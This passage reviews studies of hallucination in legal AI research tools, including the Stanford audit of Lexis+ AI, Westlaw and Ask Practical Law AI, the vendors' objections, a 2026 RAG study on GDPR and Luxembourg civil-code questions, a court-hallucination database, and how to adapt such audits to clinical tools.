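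An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, a correct answer that the American Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count as accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided this, as hallucinated if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and as incomplete if it cited nothing. Refusals and irrelevant replies also counted as incomplete.

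Three people marked the answers by hand. A fourth re-marked 48 of them without seeing the first marks, and gave the same mark for 85%. The table is calculated from the published counts, and its last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
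| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 49% | 43% | 8% | 47% |

(Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the earlier preprint, gives Westlaw a rate of over 34%.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered most questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to only 74 of the 202 questions, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated. When only complete answers are counted, Lexis+ AI was the only tool clearly more reliable than GPT-4.

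The study does not report how often each product declined to answer, because the "incomplete" column combines refusals with irrelevant replies and correct answers that lacked a citation. Some abstentions also count as accurate, since a tool got full credit on false-premise questions for replying that it could find no relevant source.

Magesh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues as a baseline without retrieval. In that study, general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, but the questions were different, so comparing those figures with the 17% to 33% here doesn't measure the benefit of retrieval. GPT-4's 43% on the same 202 questions is a better comparison, though it may be inflated because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention.

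The benefit also varied with the type of question. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the ten questions about who wrote an opinion, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw hallucinated on none, though most of their responses were incomplete. On the 22 false-premise questions, GPT-4 hallucinated twice, Lexis+ AI four times and Westlaw five times.

### How the answers went wrong

Each product lists the documents its search found, though not the exact passages the model received. The researchers compared these lists with the answers to work out likely causes. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes.

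| Likely cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI often failed to find relevant sources. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term with similar wording. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them. In one answer, it took a promise that the defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life, had made to its players and attributed it to a court.

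Better search would not have prevented some of these errors. Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal of the decisions that established it, and one article had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Longer answers have more chances to include a false statement, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If false statements were equally common per word in both products, about 31% of Westlaw's complete answers would contain at least one. In fact 44% did, so length probably explains only part of the difference between the products' error rates.

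Westlaw's answers also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after the model writes the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against citing bad law makes it harder to check the claims that are most likely to be false.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. In a comment printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the product for research into primary law, which was not its purpose. In a separate reply, the company said it had designed the product to decline questions unrelated to its source content, "such as many of those in the study". Many of the incomplete answers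 may therefore be correct abstentions under the company's own policy. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also criticized the study for challenging an executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", because he had made the claim about AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not yet tested.

Magesh and colleagues reply that Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after they released their results. Thomson Reuters says it gave access in the days before publication. The researchers tested the product in late May and added the results, which answered the objection. AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters had recommended, had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

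Thomson Reuters then said that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). This doesn't necessarily contradict the study's 42%, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. They say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use, because only the vendors know what customers ask. For example, a tool that answered 42% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones accurately would be 90% accurate overall if one question in seven were hard. Outsiders would need the company's questions and marking rules to check its figure.

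Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, encouraged customers to compare the accuracy of competing products themselves. That is sensible, but if a firm checks only 20 answers, its accuracy estimate will have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presented the result as a win over Ask Practical Law AI but omitted the caveat that the two products search very different collections. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. Magesh and colleagues interpret such a promise to mean only that the links lead to real documents, which may not support the answer.

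LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to cover older versions of the products. Its percentages shouldn't be used to choose a product today. But newer models don't always produce more reliable citations. Demir cites a 2026 study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

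### Eight research systems on two bodies of law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides more recent evidence, though from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems built for research with older models, not from commercial products. The eight systems pair each of four models with either BM25, a search method that matches keywords, or E5, which matches meaning. The test has 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code.

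The analysis splits each answer into claims and compares each claim with the evidence. The broad count includes every answer with a claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. The strict count includes only answers with a contradicted claim.

| System | GDPR: broad, strict | Civil code: broad, strict |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5%, 20.8% | 45.8%, 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1%, 20.8% | 41.1%, 27.9% |
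| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9%, 14.7% | 15.5%, 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1%, 10.7% | 8.3%, 16.6% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3%, 24.1% | 32.1%, 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5%, 10.7% | 13.7%, 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1%, 11.4% | 9.5%, 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2%, 5.3% | 22.0%, 20.8% |

A contradicted claim belongs in both the strict and broad counts, so the strict rate should never be higher than the broad one. It is higher in five of the 16 results, and the paper does not explain why. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the broad rates are safer to use, and claims about which system makes the more serious errors are doubtful.

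A tool's score on one body of law is a poor guide to its score on another. By the broad count, BM25 with Mixtral tied for the best (lowest) rate on the GDPR but had the second highest on the civil code. With Llama, BM25 did better than E5 on the GDPR but worse on the civil code. The two tests differ in both language and subject, so the results don't show which caused the reversals.

Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the questions. On the civil code, Llama with BM25 retrieval hallucinated on 26% of questions in the style of a legal expert and 80% of those in the style of an ordinary citizen. With E5 retrieval, it did worse on the expert questions (36% against 23%). A firm that tests a public advice tool only with its lawyers' questions could therefore get a misleading result.

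Systems with similar hallucination rates per answer can also differ widely in the share of their claims that are hallucinated. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with Mixtral both hallucinated in about a fifth of their answers. BM25 with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were hallucinated, while E5 with Mixtral averaged only six, of which 4.7% were hallucinated.

Some questions assumed something untrue, such as that the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The original test had only 13 of these, and BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on none of them, which Das and colleagues describe as resilience. They then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, many of which had false premises. In ten of 12 comparisons, the systems hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general research questions.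 GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 in every pairing. On the civil code, its hallucination rates with the two search methods were 32% and 39%, compared with 10% and 6.5% for GPT-4. GPT-5's earlier result was probably due to the small sample.

Magesh and colleagues found that false-premise questions were comparatively easy for the tools they tested. They gave credit for replies that no source existed, and some of their premises were absurd. A plausible but false rule is probably harder to reject.

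None of these rates measures abstention, and a system that always declined would score a perfect 0%.

### False citations in court

Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters that involve AI hallucinations. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Checking only that the cited case exists would miss these errors.

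The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If there were 100,000, 2,203 would be 2.2% of them, and if there were ten million, it would be 0.02%. The count also leaves out errors that a lawyer corrected before filing and those that no judge or opponent noticed. That number can grow because more people use AI, courts check more citations, or the tools make more mistakes.

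Commercial research tools, like general chatbots, contribute to the problem. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who drafted filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The case shows that such errors reach the courts, but not how often.

### Missing document, failed search or misjudged knowledge?

Audits cover difficulties that most controlled experiments leave out, such as overruled cases, courts that disagree, and long answers with many claims. They are much less useful for finding out why a tool failed.

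Westlaw's responses were incomplete for nine of the ten questions about who wrote an opinion. Its database should contain those opinions, so missing documents are an unlikely cause. The search may not have retrieved them, the model may have overlooked the name, or the tool may have given the right name without a citation. The published counts are consistent with all three explanations. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete responses to nine of the ten, but there the documents probably were missing, since there is little reason for a guide to legal practice to record who wrote an old opinion.

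Three checks would help to separate the causes:

| Check | Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Search the collection by hand | No document answers the question | Missing document |
| Read the passages the model received | The collection has the answer, but the passages do not | Failed search |
| Put the question to the model many times without passages | The tool answered without a supporting passage, although the model rarely gets the question right | Misjudged knowledge |

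If the passages contain the answer and the tool still answers wrongly, the model has misread or ignored them. An outside auditor can often do the first check but seldom the other two, because vendors don't show the exact passages or give access to the underlying model. Demir's CaseHOLD test avoids this problem by controlling whether the right holding is on the list, but it does not include the search.

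### Auditing a clinical tool

The percentages for legal tools can't replace an audit of a clinical tool, which has different documents and users. Most of the medical studies described earlier can't either, because they tested models on examination questions rather than testing complete products. Magesh and colleagues' design would work for a clinical audit with a few changes.

Their definition counts any false statement, so it would treat a wrong publication date for a guideline the same as a missed contraindication. A clinical audit should separately report errors that could harm a patient. It should also count requests for more information separately from refusals.

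For each question a tool declines, auditors should also record whether its document collection contained the answer. A tool that relies on official drug leaflets, for example, should usually decline safety questions about drugs whose leaflets it lacks. Suppose a tool declines 30 of 100 questions. If the collection contained the answers to 25 of them, the vendor needs to improve the search or make the model less cautious. If it contained the answers to only two, the tool was right to abstain on most of the 30, and the vendor needs to add documents.
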